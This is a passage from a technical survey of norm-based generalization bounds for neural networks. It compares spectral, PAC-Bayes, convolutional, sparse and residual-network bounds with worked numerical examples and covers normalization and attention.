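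In a w-by-w matrix of independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation σ, the spectral norm grows like σ√w, up to a logarithm. Since rescaling the layers of a ReLU network changes neither its function nor S, the proof can assume that all spectral norms equal the same number β. The largest permitted noise is then

σ = γ/(42 · L · B · β^(L−1) · √(w ln(4Lw))).

The prior may not depend on the trained weights, so the proof repeats the calculation for a grid of values of β. For ten layers and 50,000 examples the grid needs only about 17 values. Substituting σ into the KL formula gives the theorem. With f_i for the Frobenius norm of W_i, and again without constants and logarithms, the complexity term is

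(B/(γ√n)) · S · L√w · (Σ (f_i/s_i)²)^(1/2).

This bound has the same product S and again sums the second norm across layers, but here the width appears explicitly, as √w.

The two groups influenced each other's results. The first preprint of Bartlett and colleagues used the sum of the absolute values of all entries instead of the sum of the row lengths. For dense matrices the sum over entries can be √w times larger, and there the PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues was smaller. The revised version uses row lengths and is never worse than the PAC-Bayes bound, apart from logarithms. The PAC-Bayes bound follows from it by two inequalities. The sum of a matrix's row lengths is at most √w times its Frobenius norm, and the sum with exponents 2/3 and 3/2 is at most L times the square root of the sum of squares. The two bounds agree when all rows have the same length and all layers have the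 same norms. If a layer of width 1,000 has a single non-zero row, its term in the PAC-Bayes bound is about 32 times larger than in the row-length bound.

### Orthogonal layers and parameter counting

An orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths, so a network of L orthogonal w-by-w layers has S = 1, the best case for a bound that contains S. When the reference matrices are zero, each layer has w rows of length 1, which gives b_i = w and f_i = √w. The correction of Bartlett and colleagues is then L^(3/2) · w. The PAC-Bayes factor is L√w · √(Lw), which also equals L^(3/2) · w. *On Tighter Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2018) lists the same rate for both bounds when every spectral norm is 1.

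For L = 10, w = 1,000 and B = γ = 1, the correction is 31,623. Ignoring constants and logarithms, both bounds are about 141 for CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, and bringing them below 1 takes more than 10⁹ examples. With the constants from the proofs, the covering bound needs about 5 × 10¹⁷ examples and the PAC-Bayes bound about 1.5 × 10¹⁴. The noise in the PAC-Bayes proof illustrates why these numbers are so large. Its standard deviation is 0.000023, while a typical weight in such a matrix is about 0.03, so the proof allows each weight to vary by less than 0.1%.

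The network has ten million weights. Neyshabur and colleagues compare the spectral bounds with a VC bound that scales as Lw/√n. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Nong and Ledent, 2026) gives the same rate for more recent parameter-counting bounds.

| Bound | Scaling for orthogonal layers | Examples needed for L = 10, w = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of Frobenius norms (Golowich and colleagues) | √L · w^(L/2)/√n | 10³¹ |
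| Covering (Bartlett and colleagues) | L^(3/2) · w/√n | 10⁹ |
| PAC-Bayes (Neyshabur and colleagues) | L^(3/2) · w/√n | 10⁹ |
| Parameter counting | L · w/√n | 10⁸ |

The spectral bounds are much better than the bound based on the product of Frobenius norms, but here they still require L times as many examples as a bound based on the number of weights.

Norm-based bounds can be smaller than parameter-counting bounds when the layers have more structure. If each layer has effective rank r, the PAC-Bayes bound scales as L^(3/2) · √(wr)/√n, which is below the parameter-counting rate when r is less than w/L, or 100 in the example. A large square matrix of independent random entries has an effective rank of about w/4, or 250, so a freshly initialized network would not meet this condition. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that, in general, norm-based bounds can improve on parameter counting only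 if training leaves some special structure in the weights.

Even this comparison assumes that BS/γ is about 1. With ten layers of spectral norm 1.5, S is about 58, and the required number of examples grows by a factor of S², or about 3,325. If γ stays at 1, the effective rank would have to fall below 0.03 to compensate, but it is never less than 1. Li and colleagues avoid the product of spectral norms by limiting how sensitive the network actually is to its inputs at the training examples.

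### Noise that differs by direction

The PAC-Bayes proof adds the same amount of noise to every weight, although a trained network may be far more sensitive to some changes than to others. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, let the noise vary by direction. They describe the network's response with a sensitivity matrix A, chosen so that noise u changes no score by more than the length of Au. They seek the noise distribution that minimizes the KL divergence while keeping this length below γ/4 with probability one half. To find a solution, they minimize a simpler upper bound on the KL divergence, and the resulting distribution puts less noise in the directions that A stretches most.

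The result depends on A, which in the simplest case treats all directions within a layer as equally sensitive. The factor w ln(Lw) inside the square root of the 2017 bound then becomes w², which is worse for wide networks. It grows because this version measures the noise by its Frobenius norm, of order σw, while the original proof used the spectral norm, of order σ√w. In the orthogonal example, this version requires about 10¹² examples, while the 2017 bound requires 10⁹, or 10¹⁰ with the logarithm included.

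A second choice of A would improve the bound much more. A network with K output scores can respond to very small noise in only K directions per layer, so Yi and colleagues use a matrix of rank K, and the width factor becomes K. With ten classes, the orthogonal example would need about 10⁷ training samples, fewer than parameter counting requires. But the proof approximates the change in the output to first order and drops the remainder. The noise per weight no longer shrinks as the layers get wider, so the spectral norm of each noise matrix grows like √w, and the remainder need not be small. The K sensitive directions also vary from input to input, while the first lemma requires the scores to be stable on all inputs at once. Until a proof controls both effects, the result is better read as an estimate than as a guarantee.

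### Margins in AlexNet

Bartlett and colleagues also tested whether their measure distinguishes easy learning problems from hard ones. They trained two networks, both a version of AlexNet, on CIFAR-10, one with the true labels and the other with random labels. They used plain stochastic gradient descent without weight decay or batch normalization, and recorded the generalization gap and the product of the spectral norms during training.

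The product followed the gap closely, whereas the Euclidean norm of all the weights did not. The product kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth.

The margins at the end of training show the same effect. Before normalization, their distribution looked similar for true and random labels. Bartlett and colleagues then divided each margin by the complexity factors of their bound, a kind of normalization that *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) calls critical for a valid bound. The normalized margins were clearly smaller for random labels. They were far larger for MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, than for CIFAR-10, but random labels made the MNIST margins small too. CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, had margins about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues connect this with the high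 test error on CIFAR-100, although a network can learn something from its labels, unlike from random ones. Weight decay made no visible difference to the margins.

In a smaller test linking margins to robustness, Bartlett and colleagues added random noise to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest margins. The noise changed the predicted label in 5.86% of cases, compared with 0.04% for images with high margins.

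These comparisons are all relative. The plot of the spectral norms rescales them so that the curve for random labels meets the corresponding curve for the generalization gap, and the normalized margins omit constants and logarithms. The paper uses the bound only to compare distributions, so the experiments do not show that it is below 1 for any of these networks. Neyshabur and colleagues note that Dziugaite and Roy had by then computed non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds numerically, and that these were much tighter than either spectral bound. The experiments also give no particular support to the (2,1) norm, because the figures use the sum of absolute entries from the first preprint, and Bartlett and colleagues report that replacing it with the (2,1) or Frobenius norm made a negligible difference.

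### Output scale and richness

Bartlett and colleagues prove a lower bound by showing that deep ReLU networks contain all linear functions. Take a weight vector a of length R. The first layer computes a · x and −a · x in two neurons, and the ReLU keeps whichever is positive. The middle layers pass both values on unchanged, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first, which restores a · x. The first and last layers have spectral norms √2 · R and √2, and the others have spectral norm 1, so S = 2R. The complexity of the network class is therefore at least that of the linear functions, which for inputs of length B is of order

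B · S/√n.

Like the one-neuron networks, this construction shows that a bound on the Rademacher complexity of the scores must contain S, but not that it must contain the correction factor. For the ten orthogonal layers, the lower bound is of order 1/√n, while the upper bound is 31,623/√n even without its constants.

Nong and Ledent object that lower bounds of this type reflect the scale of the output more than the complexity of the class. Multiplying every linear function by 1,000 multiplies the complexity by 1,000 but changes no predicted label. They add that such results do not cover bounded losses or networks whose spectral norms are of order 1. With the ramp loss, for example, linear functions of D coordinates have a complexity of at most order √(D/n), however large R is. Li and colleagues prove a comparable limit for deep networks with a bounded loss, where the complexity is at most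 of order √(Lwr/n) for layers of rank r, times a logarithmic factor that depends on the norms.

Other lower bounds do measure the richness of the network class. *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (2018) proves a lower bound that exceeds the Lipschitz constant for networks with one hidden layer. That bound does not hold for linear networks, so output scale alone cannot explain it. *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) describes a stronger result by Daniely and Granot from 2019. They show that networks with bounded spectral norms, width at most D and inputs of norm up to √D can produce every labelling of some set of about D² points (up to logarithmic factors) with a constant margin.

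For D = 100 that is about 10,000 points, whereas linear functions can do this for only 100. At constant depth, the spectral bounds require about B²w² = D³ examples, or a million, while parameter counting requires about D², which matches the lower bound. In this setting, the class is about as rich as its number of weights suggests, even with limits on the spectral norms. To improve on parameter counting here, a bound must use another restriction, such as low effective rank or a short distance from the reference matrices.

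## How convolution and sparse connections change the bound

The architecture of a convolutional network restricts its weights. A convolutional layer applies a small set of weights, called the filter, to each patch of the image in turn. A 3×3 filter on a greyscale image has nine weights and covers nine pixels at each position. The connections are sparse, because each output depends on only a few inputs, and the weights are shared, because every position uses the same filter. The bounds described so far do not use either property.

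They still apply, because convolution is a linear operation and therefore has a full matrix. Take the filter (3, 4) and an input of six pixels, and move the filter two pixels at a time. The matrix has the rows

- (3, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0),
- (0, 0, 3, 4, 0, 0),
- (0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 4).

The filter has length 5, but the Frobenius norm of the matrix is 5√3, or about 8.66. In general, a layer with p positions repeats its filter p times, so the Frobenius norm of the full matrix is √p times that of the filter. The sum of the row lengths is p times the filter's length, or 15 in the example.

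The spectral norm of the full matrix, by contrast, is 5 in this example, the same as the filter's, because the three patches do not overlap. If each pixel belongs to at most m patches, the full matrix's spectral norm is at most √m times the filter's. For a 3×3 filter that moves one pixel at a time, m is 9, so the full matrix's spectral norm is at most three times the filter's, however large the image is.

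Practical layers have several channels, so each position holds a list of numbers instead of one. The filter is then a matrix with one row per output channel and one column per number in the patch, and the same factors apply. On a zero-padded 32×32 CIFAR-10 image, a 3×3 filter has 1,024 positions, so the Frobenius norm of its full matrix is 32 times that of the filter. The bound of Golowich and colleagues multiplies these norms, so five such layers contribute a factor of 32^5, or about 34 million. Five identity matrices of width 1,024 contribute the same factor, and each is itself a convolution whose filter has a single weight of 1.

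In the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues, the sum of row lengths is 1,024 times too large in each layer. The bound adds these sums across layers, so it grows by a factor of 1,024 rather than 1,024⁵. Both penalties also grow with image resolution, because doubling the height and width of every image quadruples the number of positions, even if the sharper images are no harder to classify.

The version of Golowich and colleagues' bound that limits the sum of the absolute weights entering each neuron avoids the problem, because that sum is the same for every copy of the filter. However, it depends more strongly on patch size. If the 576 weights of a 3×3 filter with 64 input channels are equal and together have Euclidean length 1, their absolute values sum to 24, and the bound multiplies such sums across layers.

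### Counting each shared weight once

A direct fix is to return to parameter counting, counting each shared weight once. A layer with 3×3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 9 · 64 · 64 = 36,864 weights, while its full matrix on a 32×32 image has about 4.3 billion entries.

Li and colleagues proved a bound in 2018 that takes weight sharing into account, but it requires orthonormal filters. Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues, in *Norm-Based Generalisation Bounds for Deep Multi-Class Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), note that typical image networks violate this assumption. Long and Sedghi removed it in *Size-free generalization bounds for convolutional neural networks* (2020). As Ledent and colleagues describe the result, the gap is at most of order

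√( (N · (s₁ + … + s_L + ln(1/γ)) + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

where N is the number of weights, with each shared weight counted once, and s_i is an upper limit on the spectral norm of layer i's full matrix.

The proof treats the network as a function of its weights. Suppose that moving the weights by a distance r changes the scores by at most K · r. A grid of weight settings with spacing t/K then gives a list of functions that covers the class with error t. With N weights, the list contains on the order of (K/t)^N functions, and the logarithm of this number is about N · ln(K/t). The constant K contains a product over the layers, but the bound depends only on the logarithm of that product, which is at most the sum of the s_i. For ten layers of spectral norm 1.5, the product of spectral norms is about 58, while the sum is 15 and appears under a square root in the bound.

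The drawback of this bound is its factor of N, the number of weights. ResNet-50, a standard image network, has about 23 million weights, and MNIST has about 50,000 training images, so √(N/n) is already about 21. The bound stays this large even if training barely changes the weights, because N includes all of them.

### Treating patches as data points

Ledent and colleagues published the first version of their bound on the same day as Long and Sedghi, and they took the opposite route. They keep the form of the spectral bound but measure each filter once. Without constants and logarithms, a simplified version of their complexity term is

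(B/(γ√n)) · S · (Σ (√p_i · b_i/s_i)^(2/3))^(3/2).

S and s_i still refer to the full matrices, but b_i now uses the filter matrix: subtract its reference, then add up the lengths of the rows. The number p_i counts the positions left after pooling, which merges neighbouring outputs, usually by keeping the largest. The last layer is fully connected and contributes the Frobenius norm of the difference between its weight matrix and the reference, without a factor for positions.

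For a layer with 1,024 positions, the old bound multiplies the filter's row lengths by 1,024 and the new one by 32. If the layer pools its outputs in 2×2 blocks, 256 positions remain and the new bound's factor drops to 16.

The proof changes what counts as a data point. Bartlett and colleagues measure the error of a cover by adding up squared errors over all outputs of a layer, so a filter that acts at 1,024 positions contributes its error 1,024 times. Ledent and colleagues instead cut every image into patches and treat each combination of image, patch and output channel as a separate data point for a linear function. They then apply a covering theorem from 2002 that controls the largest error at any data point. If the filter lies within distance a of its reference in the Frobenius norm, and no patch is longer than b, the logarithm of the covering number at error t is at most about

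(a²b²/t²) · ln(number of data points),

apart from constants and other logarithmic terms. With 50,000 images, 1,024 patches and 64 channels, there are 3.3 billion data points. The logarithm of that number is 22, compared with 11 for 50,000, so the repeated use of the filter only doubles the logarithm. The factor √p_i appears when the error passes to the next layer, because an error of t at each of p positions can add up to a vector of length √p · t.

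The full theorem also replaces the length of a whole image, or of a whole layer's output, with the length of its longest patch. In a 32×32 image of uniform brightness, a 3×3 patch has √(9/1,024), or about 9%, of the image's length.

This bound shrinks to order 1/√n as the weights approach their reference values, which the bound of Long and Sedghi cannot do. Its drawback is that it contains the product S itself rather than the logarithm of S. Ledent and colleagues attribute the difference to which quantities the proof puts inside the logarithm, and conclude that no bound of this form can have both advantages. They add that a 2019 bound by Lin and Zhang, which counts parameters within each layer and then chains the layers, has both drawbacks.

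The argument also depends on weight sharing, because it covers one linear function per layer, applied to many patches. If every position had its own filter, there would be p functions to cover, even if their norms were equal.

### Peeling along a tree

Galanti, Xu and colleagues, in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Sparse Neural Networks* (2023), do not need this assumption. They start from the peeling argument of Golowich and colleagues and use the fact that each neuron has few inputs. Their bound depends on ρ, the product of the Frobenius norms of the filters in each layer. If a layer's filters differ between positions, only the largest of their norms enters the product.

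The earlier version of the paper, *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks*, illustrates the proof with a binary tree. The input has 2^L pixels, and each layer combines its inputs in pairs, so a single number remains after L layers. Each neuron in layer l has two weights, whose vector has Euclidean norm at most M_l, so ρ is the product of M₁ to M_L.

The output neuron combines two subtrees. For given random signs, let Q₁ and Q₂ measure how strongly the outputs of the two subtrees, after the activation, match the signs. The best output weights reach a match of

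M_L · √(Q₁² + Q₂²) ≤ M_L · √2 · max(Q₁, Q₂).

The factor √2 comes from the neuron's two inputs and does not depend on how many neurons the layer contains. The better subtree is itself a tree with L − 1 layers, so the step can be repeated. As in the dense case, removing each activation puts a factor of 2 in front of the exponential. After L steps a single pixel j is left, and the exponent contains

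ρ · √(2^L) · |Σ ε_i x_ij|,

where x_ij is the value of pixel j in image i. Any of the 2^L pixels could be the one that remains, so the proof adds up the exponentials for all of them, which contributes another factor of 2^L. The logarithm turns the total of 4^L into 2L ln 2. With the best choice of λ, the result is

R ≤ (√(4L ln 2) + 1) · ρ · √(2^L) · V/√n,

where V² is the mean squared value of the pixel for which this mean is largest.

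If all pixels have the same mean square, V is at most B/√(2^L). The factor √(2^L) then cancels, which leaves

R ≤ (√(4L ln 2) + 1) · ρ · B/√n.

The dense bound has the same form, with a 2 in place of the 4 and the product P of the full matrices' Frobenius norms in place of ρ. Layer l of the tree has 2^(L−l) neurons, so its full matrix has norm M_l · 2^((L−l)/2). Adding the exponents over all layers gives

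P = ρ · 2^(L(L−1)/4).

P is 32 times ρ for a tree with L = 5 and 32 pixels, and 2^22.5 (about 5.9 million) times ρ for a tree with L = 10 and 1,024 pixels. The slightly larger depth factor reduces these gains by about a quarter. The number of examples needed grows with the square of the bound, so the dense bound requires about 600 times as many examples at L = 5 and more than 10¹³ times as many at L = 10.

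On such a tree, the bound is also smaller than that of Ledent and colleagues. The patches don't overlap and each filter is a single vector, so the spectral norm of each full matrix equals the filter's length and both bounds contain ρ. The remaining factor is at least L^(3/2) in Ledent and colleagues' bound but only about √L in this one. With many channels, Ledent and colleagues' bound can be the smaller one. A filter matrix with 64 orthonormal rows has Frobenius norm 8 and spectral norm 1, so five such layers multiply ρ by 32,768 but leave the product of the filters' spectral norms unchanged. Galanti and colleagues state that neither bound is better in general.

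The table compares what the bounds charge for using a 3×3 filter at 1,024 positions, relative to the size of the filter itself.

| Bound | Factor for one layer | Across layers | If every position has its own filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golowich and colleagues, full matrices | 32 | multiplied | no change |
| Bartlett and colleagues, full matrices | 1,024 | added | no change |
| Long and Sedghi | none | weights added | 1,024 times as many weights |
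| Ledent and colleagues | 32, or 16 with 2×2 pooling | added | proof fails |
| Galanti and colleagues | 3, before the effect of pixel size | multiplied | no change |

### The product of kernel sizes

The 3 in the last row is the square root of the kernel size k, the number of positions each neuron takes input from. For a general network, the factor √(2^L) in the tree bound becomes √(k₁ · k₂ · … · k_L). Nong and Ledent object that this makes the bound explicitly exponential in depth, because the required number of examples then includes a factor of k^L. The product of the filters' Frobenius norms can add more exponential growth.

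Galanti and colleagues had already pointed out in 2023 that the size of the pixels can cancel this factor. They call an image β-balanced if no pixel's squared length is more than β times the average. On the binary tree, the kernel sizes and the pixel size together then contribute only √β, where β depends on the images alone. In the worst case, an image has a single nonzero pixel and nothing cancels. The tree bound is then larger by a factor of √(2^L), and its advantage over the dense bound falls from a factor of 32 to 5.7 for L = 5, and from 5.9 million to about 185,000 for L = 10.

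Natural images are rarely so extreme, but even perfect balance cancels the whole factor only if the patches do not overlap. Without overlap, the product of the kernel sizes equals the number of pixels, which limits the depth. A 1,024-pixel image allows ten layers of non-overlapping pairs but only three of non-overlapping 3×3 patches. Most convolutional networks use overlapping patches and can have any depth. With ten layers of 3×3 filters, the product of the kernel sizes is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Balanced pixels divide this by 1,024, but the square root of the result is still about 1,845, so the objection holds for standard networks.

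The bound remains far better than the dense one in this example because each layer contributes a factor of 3 instead of 32. Nong and Ledent count non-zero weights instead of using kernel sizes, and their approach also covers sparsity that emerges in training. They acknowledge that their bounds, too, are vacuous for large, deep networks.

### Tests on CIFAR-5m and MNIST

*Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks* compares ρ/√n with the actual generalization gap. The data are two classes from CIFAR-5m, a set of about six million synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. The network has 246,886 weights in four convolutional layers with 3×3 filters and one fully connected layer.

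The training procedure keeps ρ small by fixing the norm of every layer except the last and applying weight decay to the last. It also uses the squared loss, because with the more common cross-entropy loss the norms keep growing after the network fits its training data. The results are averages over five runs.

| Examples n | ρ | ρ/√n | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
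| 500 | 99.5 | 4.45 | 0.007 | 0.188 | 0.182 |
| 5,000 | 68.4 | 0.97 | 0.031 | 0.050 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 68.0 | 0.68 | 0.035 | 0.048 | 0.013 |
| 20,000 | 64.3 | 0.46 | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.003 |
| 100,000 | 65.4 | 0.21 | 0.028 | 0.030 | 0.001 |

The product ρ levels off near 65, so ρ/√n falls roughly as 1/√n. The paper emphasizes that ρ/√n is below 1 for more than 10,000 examples, and the table shows that it crosses 1 at about 5,000. A value below 1 is unusual for a norm-based quantity in a network with far more weights than examples. But the gap shrinks faster than ρ/√n, so the ratio of ρ/√n to the gap rises from 24 with 500 examples to 52 with 10,000 and about 150 with 20,000. The last figure is rough because the test set has only 2,000 images, which gives a sampling error of about 0.004.

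More importantly, ρ/√n is not the bound. The theorem multiplies it by three factors that the plots leave out:

- the depth factor, 1 + √(2L ln(2k)), where k is the largest kernel size,
- the square root of the product of kernel sizes, multiplied by the relative size of the largest pixel,
- the length of a typical image.

It also adds a small term for the random variation in the sample, about 0.08 for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01.

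For this network the omitted factors are large. The last layer takes input from 25 positions, so the depth factor is about 7.3. The product of kernel sizes is 9⁴ · 25, or 164,025, which makes the second factor 12.7 for perfectly balanced images of 1,024 pixels. Multiplying the 0.68 at 10,000 examples by both factors gives a bound of about 63 times the length of an image. If the 3,072 coordinates of an image have a typical size of 0.5, its length is about 28 and the bound is more than 1,700. The theorem in this version also assumes that every output equals its label, which is not true of a network with a training error of 3.5%. The later version replaces this assumption with a margin.

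A second network in the same experiment has an extra fully connected layer and 650,343 weights. With 10,000 examples, its gap is 0.014, almost the same as the first network's 0.013, but its ρ/√n is 2.98, more than four times the first network's. In this comparison, ρ/√n does not predict which architecture generalizes better.

Galanti and colleagues also computed their bound for networks trained on MNIST and compared it with four others, including those of Golowich and colleagues, Long and Sedghi, and Ledent and colleagues. They set an unspecified constant in Long and Sedghi's bound to 1. Their own bound was clearly the smallest. For networks with three convolutional layers it came close to 1, which is a large improvement but still almost vacuous.

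The number of channels had little effect on any of the bounds. Depth mattered much more. The new bound grew exponentially with depth, although more slowly than Golowich and colleagues' bound. These networks use overlapping 2×2 patches, so the kernel sizes alone double the bound with each additional layer. In the earlier version's MNIST experiments, however, ρ/√n generally fell as the networks grew from six to eight layers. This is partly because ρ/√n leaves out the kernel sizes, though the architectures and training settings also differ.

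### Is weight sharing necessary?

The derivation on the tree does not require neurons in a layer to share weights. Only the largest norm in each layer enters the bound, so the bound is the same for a convolutional network and for one with a separate filter at every position. Galanti and colleagues therefore suggest that sparse connections, rather than weight sharing, are "the critical component" in the success of convolutional networks.

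The theorem shows that sparse networks without weight sharing can have a generalization guarantee that depends only weakly on their number of weights, so sharing is not necessary for such a guarantee. But an upper bound cannot establish that sharing makes no difference. Networks with shared weights are a subset of the networks whose weights are allowed to differ, and their true complexity could be much smaller than a bound that covers both. Ruling this out would require a lower bound for shared weights close to the upper bound for separate ones.

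We can calculate both complexities for a two-layer network without activations, which shows how much they can differ. The first layer applies a filter of Euclidean norm at most 1 at each of p positions, and the second combines the p results with a weight vector of Euclidean norm at most 1. For given random signs, let M be the matrix with p rows, each of which is the sum of the signed patches at one position over all n images.

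If every position has its own filter, each filter can point along its own row of M, and the best match with the signs is the Frobenius norm of M. If all positions share one filter, the same filter applies to every row, and the best match is the spectral norm. The complexities are the averages of these norms divided by n. They are equal if all patches within an image are the same, because M then has rank one. With 1,024 positions and 576 numbers per patch, the Frobenius norm can be up to 24 times the spectral norm, so weight sharing can reduce the complexity by a factor of up to 24, although ρ is the same in both cases.

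Parameter counting shows a similar difference. A ten-layer binary tree has 20 weights if each layer shares its filter and 2,046 if it does not. Nong and Ledent's bound for networks with few non-zero weights scales as √(L · N/n), where N is the number of non-zero weights. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it requires about 200 examples for the tree with shared filters and about 20,000 for the tree without them. Galanti and colleagues remark, when discussing Ledent's method, that allowing different weights for different patches would increase the capacity of the class.

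The other half of the claim, that sparse connections are the reason for good generalization, has the same difficulty. The dense and sparse bounds for the tree describe the same network, which has only one generalization gap. The factor of 5.9 million at L = 10 measures how much the dense analysis overestimates that network's complexity, not how much worse a fully connected network would do. Galanti and colleagues also cite approximation results showing that deep sparse networks can represent functions built from many small parts without the exponential number of weights that general functions in high dimensions require. These results help explain low training error, and how well the architecture matches the target function can also affect how fast the error falls with more data. But, as the paper notes, they do not show that sparse networks with more weights than examples generalize well.

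The experiments do not separate the two properties either, because the CIFAR-5m and MNIST networks have both sparse connections and shared filters. A direct test would be to train three networks on the same data: a convolutional one, one with the same connections but separate filters, and a fully connected one. If the first two had similar gaps and the third had a much larger one, that would support the claim in a way the bounds alone cannot.

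## Residual connections, normalization and attention

Residual connections, normalization layers and attention change how the norms of different layers combine, whereas sparse connections and shared weights change the norm of each layer separately. In some networks, a product of norms no longer bounds the function.

A residual block adds its input to the output of a small network f, called the branch, so it computes x + f(x). If f has Lipschitz constant a, two inputs at distance t lead to outputs at most t + at apart, so the block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + a. For a network of L blocks this gives

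Lipschitz constant ≤ (1 + a₁) · (1 + a₂) · … · (1 + a_L) ≤ e^(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_L).

With 50 blocks, the product is about 2.7 if every a is 0.02 (a sum of 1) and about 6 × 10⁸ if every a is 0.5 (a sum of 25). To keep the product at 2.7 with 500 blocks, each a would have to fall to 0.002.

The factor 1 + a is never below 1, even for a block that shrinks distances. If f(x) = −0.5x, each block halves its input, and 50 blocks have a true Lipschitz constant of about 10⁻¹⁵. The bound is still 6 × 10⁸, because a is 0.5 regardless of the sign of f. Using the identity as the reference matrix doesn't help, because it leaves the product of spectral norms unchanged.

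### Two bounds for residual networks

In their 2018 paper, Li and colleagues cover networks whose blocks compute σ(Vσ(Ux) + x), where x has w coordinates and the inner layer has q. Without constants and a logarithmic factor, the Rademacher complexity of the losses is at most

min(BJ/γ, b) · √(L · w · q / n).

Here J is an upper bound on the spectral norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input. The theorem assumes that this bound holds at the training inputs for every network in the class, and that the loss never exceeds b and changes at most 1/γ times as fast as the scores. J never needs to exceed the product of the factors 1 + a, and it can be much smaller.

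The ramp loss has b = 1, so the expression is at most √(Lwq/n), where Lwq is half the number of weights. For 50 blocks with w = q = 64 and 50,000 images, √(Lwq/n) is about 2. The bound is therefore vacuous unless BJ/γ is well below 1.

Li and colleagues remark that shortcuts make a network depend more strongly on its input, but that ResNets usually have smaller weight norms in practice. They did not measure J for a residual network. In their experiment on CIFAR-10 with a simplified VGG19, a convolutional network without shortcuts, J was about 100 times smaller than the product of the spectral norms. They also point out that such measurements only estimate the bound, which requires a limit on J over the whole class.

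He, Liu and Tao (2019), in *Why ResNet Works?*, studied whether shortcuts make a class of networks richer. They prove an upper bound on the covering number that depends on the total number of weight matrices and nonlinearities, but not on whether these are inside residual branches, so a plain chain with the same totals has the same bound. This is plausible because a shortcut has no weights and so adds no networks to the cover. Equal upper bounds do not prove equal complexity, however, and they conclude only that shortcuts "may not increase" it. The resulting margin bound falls as 1/√n and grows with the norms of the weight matrices, which they take as a justification for weight decay.

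### Normalization and the scale of the weights

A normalization layer rescales its input vector to a standard size. RMSNorm, a common version, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. With all scales equal to 1, it turns both (3, 4) and (300, 400) into (0.85, 1.13). If a weight matrix's output goes directly into RMSNorm, multiplying the matrix by a positive constant therefore leaves the function the network computes unchanged.

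Rescaling the matrix of a normalized layer changes the product of norms, unlike the offsetting rescaling of two ReLU layers. Dividing each of the matrices of 20 normalized layers by 10 reduces the product by a factor of 10²⁰ without changing any prediction. Rescaling could therefore make a bound proportional to the product arbitrarily small for any such network, so the bound cannot be correct.

A more meaningful measure compares the weights with the size of the vectors they produce. RMSNorm greatly stretches distances between vectors near zero. For example, (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) are 0.0014 apart before normalization and 2 apart after it. If every vector entering RMSNorm has length at least r, its Lipschitz constant is at most of order √w/r. Multiplying the weight matrix by 10 multiplies both its spectral norm and r by 10, so their ratio stays the same.

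The invariance does not extend to a residual branch inside a normalized sum. If a layer normalizes x + f(x), enlarging f alone gives the branch more influence relative to x, so the function changes.

### What remains in the sample requirement

Networks built from such layers are the subject of Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks*. Their proof covers the weights with a fine grid, like the convolutional bound of Long and Sedghi. To guarantee a gap of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough, up to constants, to have

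n ≥ (N · ln(L · b · Λ · √n) + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

examples. N is the number of weights, and b is now the largest limit on any layer's Frobenius norm. Λ measures how strongly a change in one layer's weights can affect the output. It contains the product of c_k(1 + a_k) over all later layers, where c_k is the Lipschitz constant of the normalization in layer k.

Cheng and colleagues call this a norm-based bound, but N is outside the logarithm, so it behaves like a parameter-counting bound. The residual product is inside the logarithm and has only a small effect. For the two 50-block networks above, with n = 50,000 and every other constant set to 1, the logarithm is about 11 when a = 0.02 and 30 when a = 0.5. The bound therefore requires fewer than three times as many examples for the second network, whereas a bound proportional to the product would require more than 10¹⁶ times as many. But with a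 million weights, even the first network's bound is about 42.

The bound can still depend on depth through the normalization constants. The theorem assumes that the vectors entering each normalization layer have length at least r > 0 for all inputs and all weights in the class. This assumption fails if the norm limits allow f(x) = −x, because the sum x + f(x) is then zero. Practical layers avoid division by zero by adding a small constant inside the square root, and Cheng and colleagues offer this as an alternative assumption. If the constant is 10⁻⁵ and the scales are 1, each c_k can be as large as 316. The product of these factors over 50 layers can then reach 10¹²⁵, which adds 288 to the logarithm. If Λ grows exponentially with depth, the required number of examples grows as N · L.

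Batch normalization, which many ResNets use, standardizes each coordinate with its mean and variance over a batch of examples. Once these statistics are fixed, the layer is linear apart from an added constant, and its Lipschitz constant can serve as c_k. During training, the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. Cheng and colleagues note that this case needs further assumptions. They track test loss and gradients in ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but do not evaluate the bound.

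### Attention has no global Lipschitz constant

A transformer represents a sequence of T tokens, such as pieces of words, by vectors x_1, …, x_T. In an attention layer, each token's output is a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, multiplied by a value matrix. The weight that token i gives to token j depends on the score x_i · Qx_j, where Q combines the learned query and key matrices. The softmax function exponentiates each of token i's scores and divides by the sum of these exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to 1.

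Suppose three tokens have one coordinate each, with values 0, R and −R, and every weight matrix is the number 1. The first token's attention scores are all zero, so its output is the plain average, which is 0. If this token moves to 0.001, its output moves by about 0.001 when R = 1. When R = 100, the attention weights shift towards the token at R and the output moves by about 6.7, which is 6,700 times as far as the token moved. This ratio grows like R², so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

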